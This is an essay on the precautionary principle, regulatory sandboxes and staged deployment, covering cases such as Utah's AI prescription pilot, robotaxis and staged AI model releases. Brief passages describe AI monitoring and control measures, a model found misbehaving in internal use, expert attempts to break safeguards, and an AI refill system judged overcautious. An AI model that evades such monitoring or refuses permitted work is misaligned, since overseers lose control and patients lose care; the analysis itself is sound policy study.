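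The Rio wording fits a weak reading of the principle, in which uncertainty does not excuse inaction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, the principle's best-known critic, accepts this reading. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), he calls it a truism, but a useful one, since nearly a fifth of Americans in one survey opposed any costly step on global warming until people were sure it was a problem. He suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify more research, stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a legal limit.

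On the strong reading of the precautionary principle, whoever wants to make a change must first show that it is safe. This burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a city wants AI to allocate its school places and the trials are inconclusive. Under the strong reading the city must hold off, whereas it could go ahead if its critics had to show that the change was unsafe.

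Other versions fall in between. One, which Sunstein takes from fellow legal scholar Richard Stewart, sets a distance limit by keeping an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm, with a margin of safety.

### Sunstein's objection

Sunstein argues that the strong reading forbids every course of action, including inaction. Requiring long trials before approving a new drug protects patients from bad drugs, but some patients may die while waiting for a good one. Approval and delay both risk deaths, and nobody can prove that either is safe. Similarly, a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. The head of the US Environmental Protection Agency reported in 2001 that the cost of removing arsenic had forced some water companies to close, and that people then dug wells and drank even worse water.

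In his view, the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They notice losses more than missed gains, and new dangers more than familiar ones. This would also explain why caution varies so much from one risk to another. Europe has been stricter than the United States about hormones in beef but less strict about mad cow disease.

The same objection would apply to a ban on AI systems that assign hospital beds. The systems might make fatal mistakes, but tired doctors make them too, so a hospital that had to prove its method safe could not let either one assign beds.

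### Can a narrower rule escape the objection?

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle but thinks several common replies to its critics fail. One is to ignore any risk with too little evidence behind it. This doesn't help when the evidence that the precaution is harmful is as strong as the evidence for the danger it targets. Another is to judge a precaution only by the danger it targets, so that giving antibiotics before surgery counts as cautious because it prevents infection. But doctors deciding whether to do this routinely have no good reason to ignore the resistant bacteria that antibiotics encourage.

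A more promising reply uses maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is too timid as a general rule. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, one option yields 7 or 6 and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first, giving up a possible extra 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 to use it only under four conditions, adapted from John Rawls:

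- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- People care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- The threats are realistic.

Buying insurance fits these conditions well, but rapid AI-driven growth does so less well. The first condition probably holds, and some of the threats are realistic. Whether the second holds depends on who is choosing. A rich country might not care much whether its output doubles or triples in twenty years, but a country that can't afford medicine would care a lot.

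Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision too easy. When they hold, many rules give the same answer, so such cases don't show which rule to follow in harder ones. The rules diverge in the earlier hospital example, where adoption was irreversible and brought either a gain of 10 or a loss of 12 in each of two periods, and waiting one period revealed which it would be. Maximin rules out immediate adoption but ranks waiting and never adopting equally, since the worst result of each is zero. Minimax regret compares how far each option could fall short of the best choice in hindsight, and picks the one with the smallest maximum shortfall. That maximum is 10 for waiting, 20 for never adopting and 24 for adopting at once, so minimax regret favors waiting.

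The two rules can also conflict. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example by Sven Ove Hansson in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether a chemical would save it. The chemical would certainly harm animals that drink the water. Maximin rules out the chemical, because the worst outcome is a dead lake and harmed animals. Minimax regret recommends it, because failing to save a lake that could have been saved would be the bigger mistake. Both rules are cautious, so an appeal to caution can't settle the choice between them.

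*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes people who concentrate on the worst case because they can't give precise probabilities from people who give bad outcomes extra weight even when they can. A government in the first group should relax its limits on AI as tests make the odds clearer, while one in the second might keep fairly strict limits even once it knows the odds.

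### Steel's consistency test

Steel's version of the principle has three adjustable parts: how bad the possible harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it, and what precaution to take. He adds two requirements, consistency and efficiency, which together define proportionality. Consistency means that the rule used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheaper of the precautions that meet the consistency requirement.

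He applies this to climate change, which could severely harm many millions of people. An effective carbon tax would cost an estimated 1% to 3.5% of world output by 2050, which he doesn't consider a catastrophe. A rule requiring precautions against plausible catastrophes therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it. A cap on automation would likewise be consistent with the rule if its worst plausible result were slower growth. If the cap might bankrupt the pension system and leave millions of old people destitute, the rule would count against it, and the government would need a milder precaution.

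A review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews raises two problems. Steel doesn't define a catastrophe or explain how to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. He also wants caution in scientific research, in the rule that regulators apply and in the government's choice of that rule, so the same harm may be counted two or three times. If scientists, regulators and legislators each doubled the weight of a possible harm, it would get eight times its proper weight. One remedy would be to keep the scientific estimates neutral and add the margin of safety once, in public, when the regulator decides.

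Steel's test answers Sunstein's objection because it allows a larger risk to outweigh a smaller one. But someone then has to judge which risk is larger, and many supporters of the principle hoped to avoid such comparisons.

### Harms that spread and cannot be undone

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* for a separate rule for ruin, meaning a loss from which there is no recovery. A 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin may look acceptable once, but people who take it often enough are almost certain to be ruined. They can't wait for evidence of ruin before acting, because by then it is too late.

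Nassim Taleb and his coauthors would apply the precautionary principle only to harms that are irreversible and can spread through a whole system. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for small-scale nuclear power, because the damage from an accident would be mostly local. But they favor severe limits on genetically modified crops, which can cross with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control. Sunstein uses the same crops to argue that precaution can itself do harm, since cheaper and healthier food might prevent many deaths.

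Taleb and colleagues count permanent destruction as an infinite harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. This raises Sunstein's problem again. If doing nothing also carries a tiny chance of ruin, perhaps from a pandemic that better technology would have stopped, then both options have an infinite expected harm and the rule gives no reason to prefer either. Choosing the option with the lower probability of ruin would be more sensible, but that requires at least rough probabilities.

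Ruin is also not inevitable if the risk of each step falls fast enough. If the first step carries a risk of 1 in 10,000 and each later step is half as risky as the one before, the total risk never exceeds 1 in 5,000, however many steps people take. Checks between steps could reduce the risk this way, but only if they can detect the danger before it arrives.

Taleb and colleagues' second argument is more directly about speed. When farmers bred crops slowly, a harmful variety usually failed in a few places before it could spread. This kind of selection works only up to a certain rate of change. If a company installs the same AI system in ten thousand firms in one week, a bad system has no chance to fail in a few firms before it reaches the rest. Limiting the share of an industry that may use any one system would help keep failures local, even if the whole industry automated quickly.

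Most failures of economic measures would not be ruin in this sense. If wages fell for ten years while output rose, many people would suffer badly, but a later government could probably repair much of the damage. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe comes closer to ruin, because it spreads through all of society and removes the means of correcting it. The ruin argument therefore most strongly supports strictly protecting those means, such as elections, courts and the practical ability to withdraw an AI system. For most other changes, governments can weigh harms against benefits.

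### What the principle would demand here

On the weak reading, a government could limit AI-driven change without proof that profit or output would stop tracking welfare. On the strong reading, anyone who wants to move the economy beyond the range where these measures have been validated must first show that they still track welfare there.

If this demand is taken literally, nobody could meet it, because the conditions in question don't exist yet. European law offers a partial answer for products that need approval in advance, such as drugs and pesticides. The European Commission explains that authorities may not permit a substance while they can't assess its risk to health, except, in unusual cases, for testing. A similar exception would let a firm go beyond the validated range in a small, reversible trial, then require it to justify each expansion with evidence from that trial. The law would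 also have to define sufficient evidence, because requiring proof that no harm could ever occur would amount to a ban. It could, for example, require three years in which household incomes and health in the trial region rose along with output.

It is also unclear who should bear the burden of proof. A drug has a manufacturer, but no single firm moves a whole economy out of its validated range. If ten thousand firms each replaced a twentieth of their staff, each could truthfully call its own effect negligible. The burden could fall on the few companies that develop the most widely used AI systems, much as drug law places it on manufacturers. Because these companies have an interest in the result, they should pay for someone else to collect the evidence.

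### When standing still also leaves the tested range

An economy can move outside the conditions in which its measures were tested without anyone proposing a change, which leaves nobody to bear the burden of proof. Suppose a country has always had at least three workers for every pensioner and will have two in thirty years. Its measures will then be operating in untested conditions with or without AI. A warming climate creates the same difficulty for farming and insurance.

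Standing still can also do enough harm to change the decision. In the hospital example, suppose a growing shortage of nurses causes a loss of 3 in every period without AI. If nothing else changes, waiting one period is worth 1.8 on average, while adopting at once is still worth 2.4. A fair version of the principle would require examining how far each course leads beyond tested conditions, how quickly, and whether people could reverse it. Population aging would often raise less concern about speed than rapid automation, because statisticians can forecast it decades ahead and have time to check the measures along the way. Global warming is also gradual by comparison, but much harder to reverse.

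A preference for the status quo may itself be a mistake. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with more reliable service than the other. About 60% of each group preferred the combination of price and reliability they already had, and fewer than 6% chose the reliability the other group was used to. To detect this bias, Bostrom and Ord propose that anyone who opposes raising some quantity should consider whether lowering it would also be bad. If they think it would, they have to explain why the present level can't be improved. Most points on a curve aren't peaks, so it would be a coincidence if the present level were the best one.

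Someone who opposes raising economic growth from 3% to 10% would probably also oppose cutting it to 1%, and so has to explain what is special about 3%. A gradualist can answer that 3% is familiar and institutions such as pensions and wage bargaining have adapted to it. Bostrom and Ord accept that long adaptation can justify keeping a level, but this argument weakens as conditions change, as they do in an aging country. They also accept that risk can justify keeping a level if the expected losses from changing it exceed the expected gains. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because surprises can be good. Extremal Goodhart is a reason to expect more bad surprises than good ones, since strong optimization tends to produce conditions where the proxy overstates welfare.

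They also concede that their test is less decisive for very large changes. In the worked example, welfare rose until the economy had moved 10 units, but by 30 it had fallen far below its starting level. Someone could oppose a jump to 30 without believing that zero was best. The test is therefore a weaker challenge to people who oppose a large, unchecked jump than to people who oppose any movement.

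Bostrom and Ord's second version of the test starts with a poison in the water supply that slightly lowers everyone's intelligence. People adopt a safe gene therapy that raises it by the same amount. Years later the poison disappears, so everyone will become more intelligent than people were before the poisoning. Hardly anyone would put the poison back, and Bostrom and Ord conclude that the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

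One could make the same argument about AI. Suppose a country uses AI to replace the output it loses as its workforce shrinks, and thirty years later the workforce recovers. Few people would want to scrap the machines just to keep output at its old level, which suggests that the extra output would have been good from the start. But by then the country would have had thirty years to learn how its measures behave when machines do much of the work. Someone could therefore consistently want to keep the machines at that point but oppose installing all of them in the first year.

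## What can a regulatory sandbox show about the world outside it?

Existing rules often forbid small, reversible trials beyond the validated range. A regulatory sandbox allows such trials by giving temporary, supervised permission to run a product on a small scale under relaxed rules.

### How a sandbox works

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, opened the first sandbox in June 2016. According to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, the FCA ran two six-month test periods a year, and firms applied to join one. An applicant had to show that its product was new, might benefit consumers and needed a live test. The FCA could then grant the firm a restricted license, waive some FCA rules or promise not to punish the firm for the test.

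The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* set strict limits on the size of each test and suggested that it last three to six months. Firms found their own customers and had to protect them from the risks of the test. At the end, a firm reported its results and either sought permission for a full launch or stopped.

Safeguards can make a test less informative. Several firms tested automated financial advice, and CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation* reports that qualified advisers often checked the software's output. One firm told customers not to act on its advice until they received a second notification. These precautions were sensible, but because of them the tests mostly showed how well the software worked when an adviser was checking it.

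Small tests also miss rare harms. If each customer has a probability *p* of serious harm, the chance that none of *n* customers is harmed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So if 1,000 customers finish a test unharmed, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 30,000 of every ten million customers.

The first two test periods drew 146 applications. The FCA accepted 50 firms, and 41 of them began testing, according to Finextra's *FCA issues sandbox progress report*. It also reports that about 90% of the firms that tested in the first period moved toward a wider launch. That rate could mean the FCA chose good firms, or that the tests were easy to pass.

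The best evidence on what sandboxes achieve comes from *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024), which used British firms' different entry dates to separate the sandbox's effect from other trends. Firms raised 15% more capital after entering, and their chance of raising any rose by half. They were also more likely to survive and to obtain patents. *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found that the benefits spread beyond the firms that took part.

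All of this is evidence about business success. A firm can raise money, survive and file patents while selling people loans they can't afford. Investors may also treat admission to the sandbox as a sign of quality and fund a firm before anyone knows whether its product is safe.

### AI sandboxes in 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with other states. Under Article 57, a company that follows the agreed plan and the regulator's guidance in good faith can't be fined for breaking the Act, though it must still pay for any damage it causes. The company receives an exit report when it leaves, and the bodies that approve AI products must take that report "positively into account". European law therefore treats a good result in the sandbox as evidence about the whole market.

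Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* lists the new deadlines set by an amendment that took effect in July 2026. Member states now have until August 2, 2027, a year longer than before, to open their sandboxes. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, apply from December 2, 2027. A country that opens its sandbox on the last day allowed will have four months before those rules start, less time than the FCA's longer tests took. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI omnibus final green light* (2026) adds that the EU's AI Office may open its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

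In October 2025, Britain's government proposed an "AI Growth Lab" that would relax selected rules for supervised AI trials in fields such as health care and transport. In the United States, Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act, introduced in September 2025, would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal rules and renew them for up to ten years in total. A ten-year exemption would outlast many products and would be hard to call a trial. Texas has had a sandbox since January 2026 that allows tests of up to 36 months, with quarterly reports.

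### Utah's AI prescription renewals

Utah's program was the first in the country to authorize AI to renew prescriptions autonomously, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026). In October 2025 the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions, and the service opened to patients in January 2026. A patient proves her identity, photographs her old prescription label and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. If the system finds a renewal appropriate, it approves one for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician. The system covers about 190 drugs and may not handle controlled substances, change a dose or start a new prescription.

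Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will not treat the renewals as unlicensed practice, but harmed patients can still sue. The permission lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and the state can end it at any time. Doctronic must report every month and may not mention the agreement in advertising without approval, which should make it harder to present admission to the sandbox as evidence of quality. Federal law also doesn't allow AI systems to prescribe, but the FDA has signaled that it won't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

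Physicians check less as the pilot grows. The agreement with Doctronic lists what the company will measure at each stage but sets no score it must reach. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy explains that a later agreement with another company, Legion, does set one.

| Stage | Physician review of Doctronic's renewals | Agreement Legion needs |
|---|---|---|
| First 250 | Every case, before the pharmacy receives it | Over 98% |
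| Next 1,000 | Every case, afterward | Over 99% |
| Later | 5–10% of cases each month | None listed |

Fixed scores are better because they stop people from deciding what counts as success after seeing the results. But 250 cases is a small sample. Legion passes the first stage if physicians disagree with its system in at most four of them. A system with a true agreement rate of 97% would pass about one time in eight.

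The state published Doctronic's first five months of results in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* explains that a second physician then reviewed the disputed cases, and at least one of the two physicians agreed with the AI 97% of the time. Because only disputed cases got a second review, that review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. Still, physicians normally disagree with each other sometimes, and the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that reviewers agreed with the system as often as with each other. The AI passed the other 28% of cases to a physician, who thought it had been too cautious in about three in ten of them.

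Agreement between the AI and physicians is a fairly weak proxy for patients' health here. The reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent evaluation. They also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if the AI didn't ask a patient about her swollen ankles, the physician couldn't know about them. The American College of Physicians told the state's medical board that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse, and that agreement rates alone don't establish safety across real patient populations.

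After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that the office had no robust evidence of benefits, because most outcome measures were scheduled for later phases. The state would therefore relax the checks based mainly on the proxy and the absence of reported serious incidents, before it knew much about the effect on health.

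In April, 11 of the 14 members of the medical board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), on the grounds that a physician still reviewed every refill. That is a good answer for the first phase, but it does little to address the later phases, which are the pilot's purpose.

The numbers are also still small. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports, from figures obtained by Utah journalists, that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September. Doctronic reports no adverse events, but even if it has missed none, 600 renewals without a serious harm are compatible with a true rate of one serious harm per 200 renewals.

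In October the state approved three more health pilots, which will have outside evaluators, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026). In November it published a draft law, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), that would let an AI system act before a clinician has examined the particular case only under a sandbox agreement. Checking a sample, or checking afterward, would not count as meaningful review, so the second and third phases of Doctronic's pilot would have to stay in the sandbox however well they went. This avoids treating a small trial as proof that a system is ready for general use, but leaves open what evidence would be enough.

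### Favorable sites and extra effort

Expanding a product from a sandbox to a whole economy takes it outside the conditions in which it was validated. The trial tested it with particular customers and a particular level of supervision, while nearly everyone else carried on as before. China has tested this kind of extrapolation more often than any other country, because its central government routinely tries policies in a few places before deciding whether to adopt them nationally.

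The economists Shaoda Wang and David Yang studied this record in *Policy Experimentation in China* (2021). They collected 19,812 government documents and identified 633 policy experiments since 1980. They compared the places that took part with the rest of the country, followed what local officials did during each trial, and examined which policies the central government extended.

In more than 80% of the experiments, the test sites were richer than the places left out. Wang and Yang attribute much of this to officials' incentives, since officials who want a policy to succeed, or want credit for it, prefer to try it where conditions are good. Local politicians also put extra resources into making the trials work, and the country could not do the same everywhere at once. The central government did not fully correct for either problem. A policy was more likely to go national if its test sites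 did well for unrelated reasons, such as a windfall from land sales.

These biases can add up. Suppose a policy adds 2 percentage points to growth in rich counties and nothing in poor ones, and half of all counties are rich. Its true average effect is 1 point. If three quarters of the test sites are rich, the trial shows an effect of 1.5 points. If extra spending adds another half point, the trial shows 2 points, twice the true effect.

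AI sandboxes have similar weaknesses. The FCA let firms recruit their own customers. Doctronic's patients must be able to photograph a label, pass an online identity check and describe their symptoms to a chatbot, which probably excludes many of the frailest people. The company also has a strong incentive to be careful while the state is reading its monthly reports. Wang and Yang studied officials with careers to advance, not software companies, so the bias may be quite different in size, though it probably runs in the same direction.

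### What appears only when everyone adopts

A perfectly representative trial with no extra effort would still miss some effects. Let *y*(*a*, *A*) be the result for one firm or person, where *a* is 1 if they use a technology and 0 if they don't, and *A* is the share of everyone else who uses it. A small trial measures

*y*(1, 0) − *y*(0, 0).

A country deciding whether everyone should adopt the technology needs to know

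*y*(1, 1) − *y*(0, 0).

The difference between the two is *y*(1, 1) − *y*(1, 0), the effect of everyone else's adoption on someone who has already adopted. A small trial provides no information about this, because *A* stays close to zero throughout.

Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and an AI tool that polishes applications makes each user twice as likely to be hired as each non-user. If one person uses it, her chance rises from 10% to about 20%. If half of them use it, users have a 13.3% chance and the others 6.7%. If everybody uses it, they all have a 10% chance again. A randomized trial would correctly show that users do twice as well as non-users, whether it enrolled two applicants or ninety, even though the tool never creates a job.

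*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2013) studied a program in France that helped young, educated people look for work. Those who received help found stable jobs more often at first, but some of those jobs would otherwise have gone to job seekers who had not received it, especially where jobs were scarce.

A sandbox trial can also mislead about wages and prices. One accounting firm in a sandbox might replace 10 of its 20 bookkeepers with software. Its costs would fall, its profit would rise, and the 10 bookkeepers could find work at other firms for about the same pay. If every firm did this, few would be left to hire them, and bookkeepers' wages would fall. Competition would also force firms to pass most of the savings on to customers, so much of the extra profit would disappear. The trial would have overstated the gain to firms and missed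 the gain to customers and the loss to bookkeepers.

Competition matters in Utah too. Doctronic's system passes more than a quarter of its requests to a physician, and the state has welcomed this caution. If ten such services each charged a few dollars, a patient refused by one could try another, and the most cautious company would lose customers. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune its system to approve more renewals. It has good reason to do this slowly while regulators watch a single pilot, but in a crowded market companies could start to compete on approval rates. Ten careful trials run one at a time would not show the effects of that competition.

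A technology may also disappoint in a small trial and do well once it is common. For example, an AI system that books deliveries with other companies' AI systems isn't much use to a company until other companies have such systems too.

### Can better trials close the gap?

Choosing test sites by lottery would remove the selection that Wang and Yang found, at little cost. A regulator could likewise invite a random sample of patients and record who declined. But a lottery doesn't remove the extra effort people put into a trial. In *Experimental Evidence on Scaling Up Education Reforms in Kenya*, Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned schools to receive an extra teacher on a short contract. Test scores rose where a charity ran the program but not where the government ran it. The remedy is for whoever will run the full program to run the trial too, with the same budget and supervision.

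To measure the effects of other people's adoption, a trial has to vary *A* on purpose. The French researchers randomly chose what share of eligible job seekers to offer help in each of 235 local labor markets: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. They then chose the individuals by lottery within each area. Comparing people who got no help across areas showed how much they lost when others were helped. A regulator could test AI hiring tools the same way, by varying the share of employers allowed to use them from city to city.

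Trials that cover a whole region can also measure effects on prices. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) worked with a charity that gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households in rural Kenya, in villages chosen at random from 653. The money was worth over 15% of local output, enough to change the local economy, but prices rose by only about 0.1%. Households that received nothing also spent more, a benefit that a small trial would have missed.

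For AI, it is hard to find a region that is economically separate enough. A Kenyan village does much of its trading nearby. Utah could let AI renew every routine prescription in the state, but drug prices, pharmacy chains' staffing and most software companies' strategies depend on the whole country. There are also few large regions to compare. If one region out of ten adopts a technology and then does best, it had a 1 in 10 chance of doing best anyway.

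Regions also get help from outside. If AI put half the office workers in one state out of work, some would move to other states, and taxpayers elsewhere would help fund federal benefits for many of those who stayed. A trial there might show people coping fairly well. When the whole country adopts the technology, workers have no unaffected state to move to, and the taxes that fund the benefits come from the same shrinking wages.

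A bad result in a sandbox is usually more informative than a good one. If an AI system gives patients the wrong drugs under close supervision, it probably shouldn't renew prescriptions for a whole state. If it does well, the regulator has learned that the next step is worth trying. The regulator should then measure what the first trial could not, such as how often patients refused by one service get the same drug from another.

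## How much does staged deployment reveal before full scale?

If a small trial goes well, a regulator can use staged deployment, which means releasing the technology to successively larger groups and requiring evidence before each expansion. Someone has to decide how large each stage will be, what results the technology needs to advance, who will watch for harm and how to withdraw the technology if it does badly.

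Drug trials are the most familiar example of staged deployment. In the United States, a company first gives a new drug to between 20 and 100 people, mainly to find a safe dose. A second phase tests whether it seems to work in up to several hundred patients. A third phase usually compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in 300 to 3,000 patients. If the FDA approves the drug, millions of people may take it, and doctors report side effects that the trials missed. The early phases do stop many drugs. By the FDA's rough figures, about 70% pass the first phase, and about a third of those that enter the second phase pass it.

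### How rare a harm can each stage find?

If a drug harms none of 3,000 patients, its rate of harm could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, the 95% confidence limit from the 3/*n* calculation used earlier for sandboxes. If 50,000 people take the drug each year, that means at most 50 harms annually. But people can use a popular AI system a billion times, which at the same rate would mean up to a million harms.

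Expanding in stages greatly reduces this risk. Suppose each stage has ten times as many uses as the one before, and the regulator stops the expansion if serious harms appear.

| Uses in a stage with no harm | Rate could still be | Harms at that rate in the next stage | Harms at that rate in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 30 | 1,000,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 30 | 100,000 |
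| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 30 | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 30 | 1,000 |

At any scale, each tenfold increase in deployment puts about 30 people at risk of a harm that the previous stage could have missed. Six such increases take a deployment from 3,000 uses to more than a billion.

The table assumes that people notice each harm quickly and know what caused it. Neither was true of Vioxx, a painkiller that the FDA approved in 1999. Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had no special reason to blame the drug. An early trial found more heart attacks with Vioxx than with another painkiller, but Merck, the manufacturer, argued that the other drug protected the heart. Then a trial of about 2,600 people found roughly twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events with Vioxx as with a placebo, and the difference appeared only after 18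 months. More than 80 million people had taken Vioxx by the time Merck withdrew it in 2004.

A smaller increase would be much harder to detect. If a drug raises patients' yearly risk of a heart attack from 1% to 1.2%, a one-year trial with 1,500 people in each group would have, on average, 15 heart attacks in the group without the drug and 18 in the group taking it. Chance alone often produces a difference that large. A trial would need more than 40,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. If ten million patients took the drug, it would cause 20,000 extra heart attacks a year.

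Most economic harms, like heart attacks, have many possible causes. A regulator therefore can't count the job losses and pay cuts caused by AI one by one, as she could count cases of a strange new rash. She needs a comparison group and may need to wait. If each of the six tenfold steps took 18 months, the whole expansion would take nine years.

### Robotaxis in California

California approves driverless taxis in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers and charge them.

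In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected that stalled robotaxis were getting in the way of fire engines. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet.

On October 2, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but still hit her. Its software misread the crash as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Three weeks later, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits but let it keep testing with safety drivers, which sent the company back to an earlier stage. The DMV said Cruise had not told it about the dragging at first, which Cruise disputed. Cruise later admitted giving federal regulators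 a false report about the crash. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

Withdrawal worked well here, partly because people in San Francisco had other ways to get around. Monitoring was weak because the state depended on the company's own account of the crash.

Waymo's weekly rides rose from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, in California and three other states. Waymo calculates that they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance (about 3 instead of 58), and 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

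Outside researchers have also found that the cars do well, though less consistently. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied about 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 through 2024, and Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that the cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers across four markets. In Austin, however, they had more. Waymo's figures through June 2026 show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, but they cover a later period and leave out minor crashes.

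Local figures can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles in Atlanta, but the true rate there could still be about 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. Human drivers would cover that distance without such a crash about 15% of the time. At the national average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles would produce only about three deaths, too few for a precise comparison. The cars also drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so their record is weak evidence about country roads.

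Still, this is about as good as the evidence from staged deployment gets. Injuries per mile are very close to what people care about in road safety, and there are good records of how humans drive. But California's stages did not require evidence about how cheap robotaxis would affect taxi drivers' pay or bus services that depend on fares.

### Staged releases of AI models

OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019 because it feared people would use the model to write fake news and spam. It published a small version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, about twelve times the size of the first, in November. By then OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and other researchers had built a copy. Bau (2026), a computer scientist, recalls wondering at the time whether withholding the model was meaningful.

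Unlike drug trials, which add participants at each stage, the GPT-2 release enlarged the model at each stage, so people's experience with one version was only partial evidence about the next. Anyone could also download and keep each version, so OpenAI could not withdraw it.

By 2026, developers were more often limiting who could use a model. In April, Anthropic gave about 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the partners, who were to use the model to find and fix flaws in important software. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations, many of them in fields such as power, water and health care, if they met its security requirements.

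Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners in the first stage had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that the main difficulty was now checking, disclosing and fixing them all. The restricted release also gave defenders a head start before many other companies had similar models, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months. But Anthropic had picked the partners because they protect software, so their behavior was poor evidence of what the general public would do.

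The next stage came on June 9, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with new safeguards, to the public. On June 2, the company had written that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release, and that as far as it knew, nobody else had either. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that less than three months before the release, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Governments, outside firms and Anthropic's own staff had spent thousands of hours trying to break the new ones. This testing is valuable evidence, but it comes from experts attacking the product, and the number of users then grew by far more than ten times in a single step.

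*Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, describes the company's current controls at three stages, starting before anyone outside the company sees a model. During research, OpenAI trains models in isolated environments without live internet access and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds. It must review a model before staff can use it, then tests its alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) and monitors it closely. It reviews the model again before public release, when the concern is large-scale misuse and misbehavior.

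The middle stage has already revealed problems. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited use by staff had exposed failures in a long-running model that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of the model's full sequence of actions. These gates have also delayed releases. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the chair of OpenAI's safety committee testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay. Two formal delays aren't many by the standards of drug trials, though the committee also asked for more data in other cases.

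Anthropic went further on November 30, when it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes the decision as a delay to the next model, including its training, which Anthropic may extend if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company therefore decides for itself when to end the delay.

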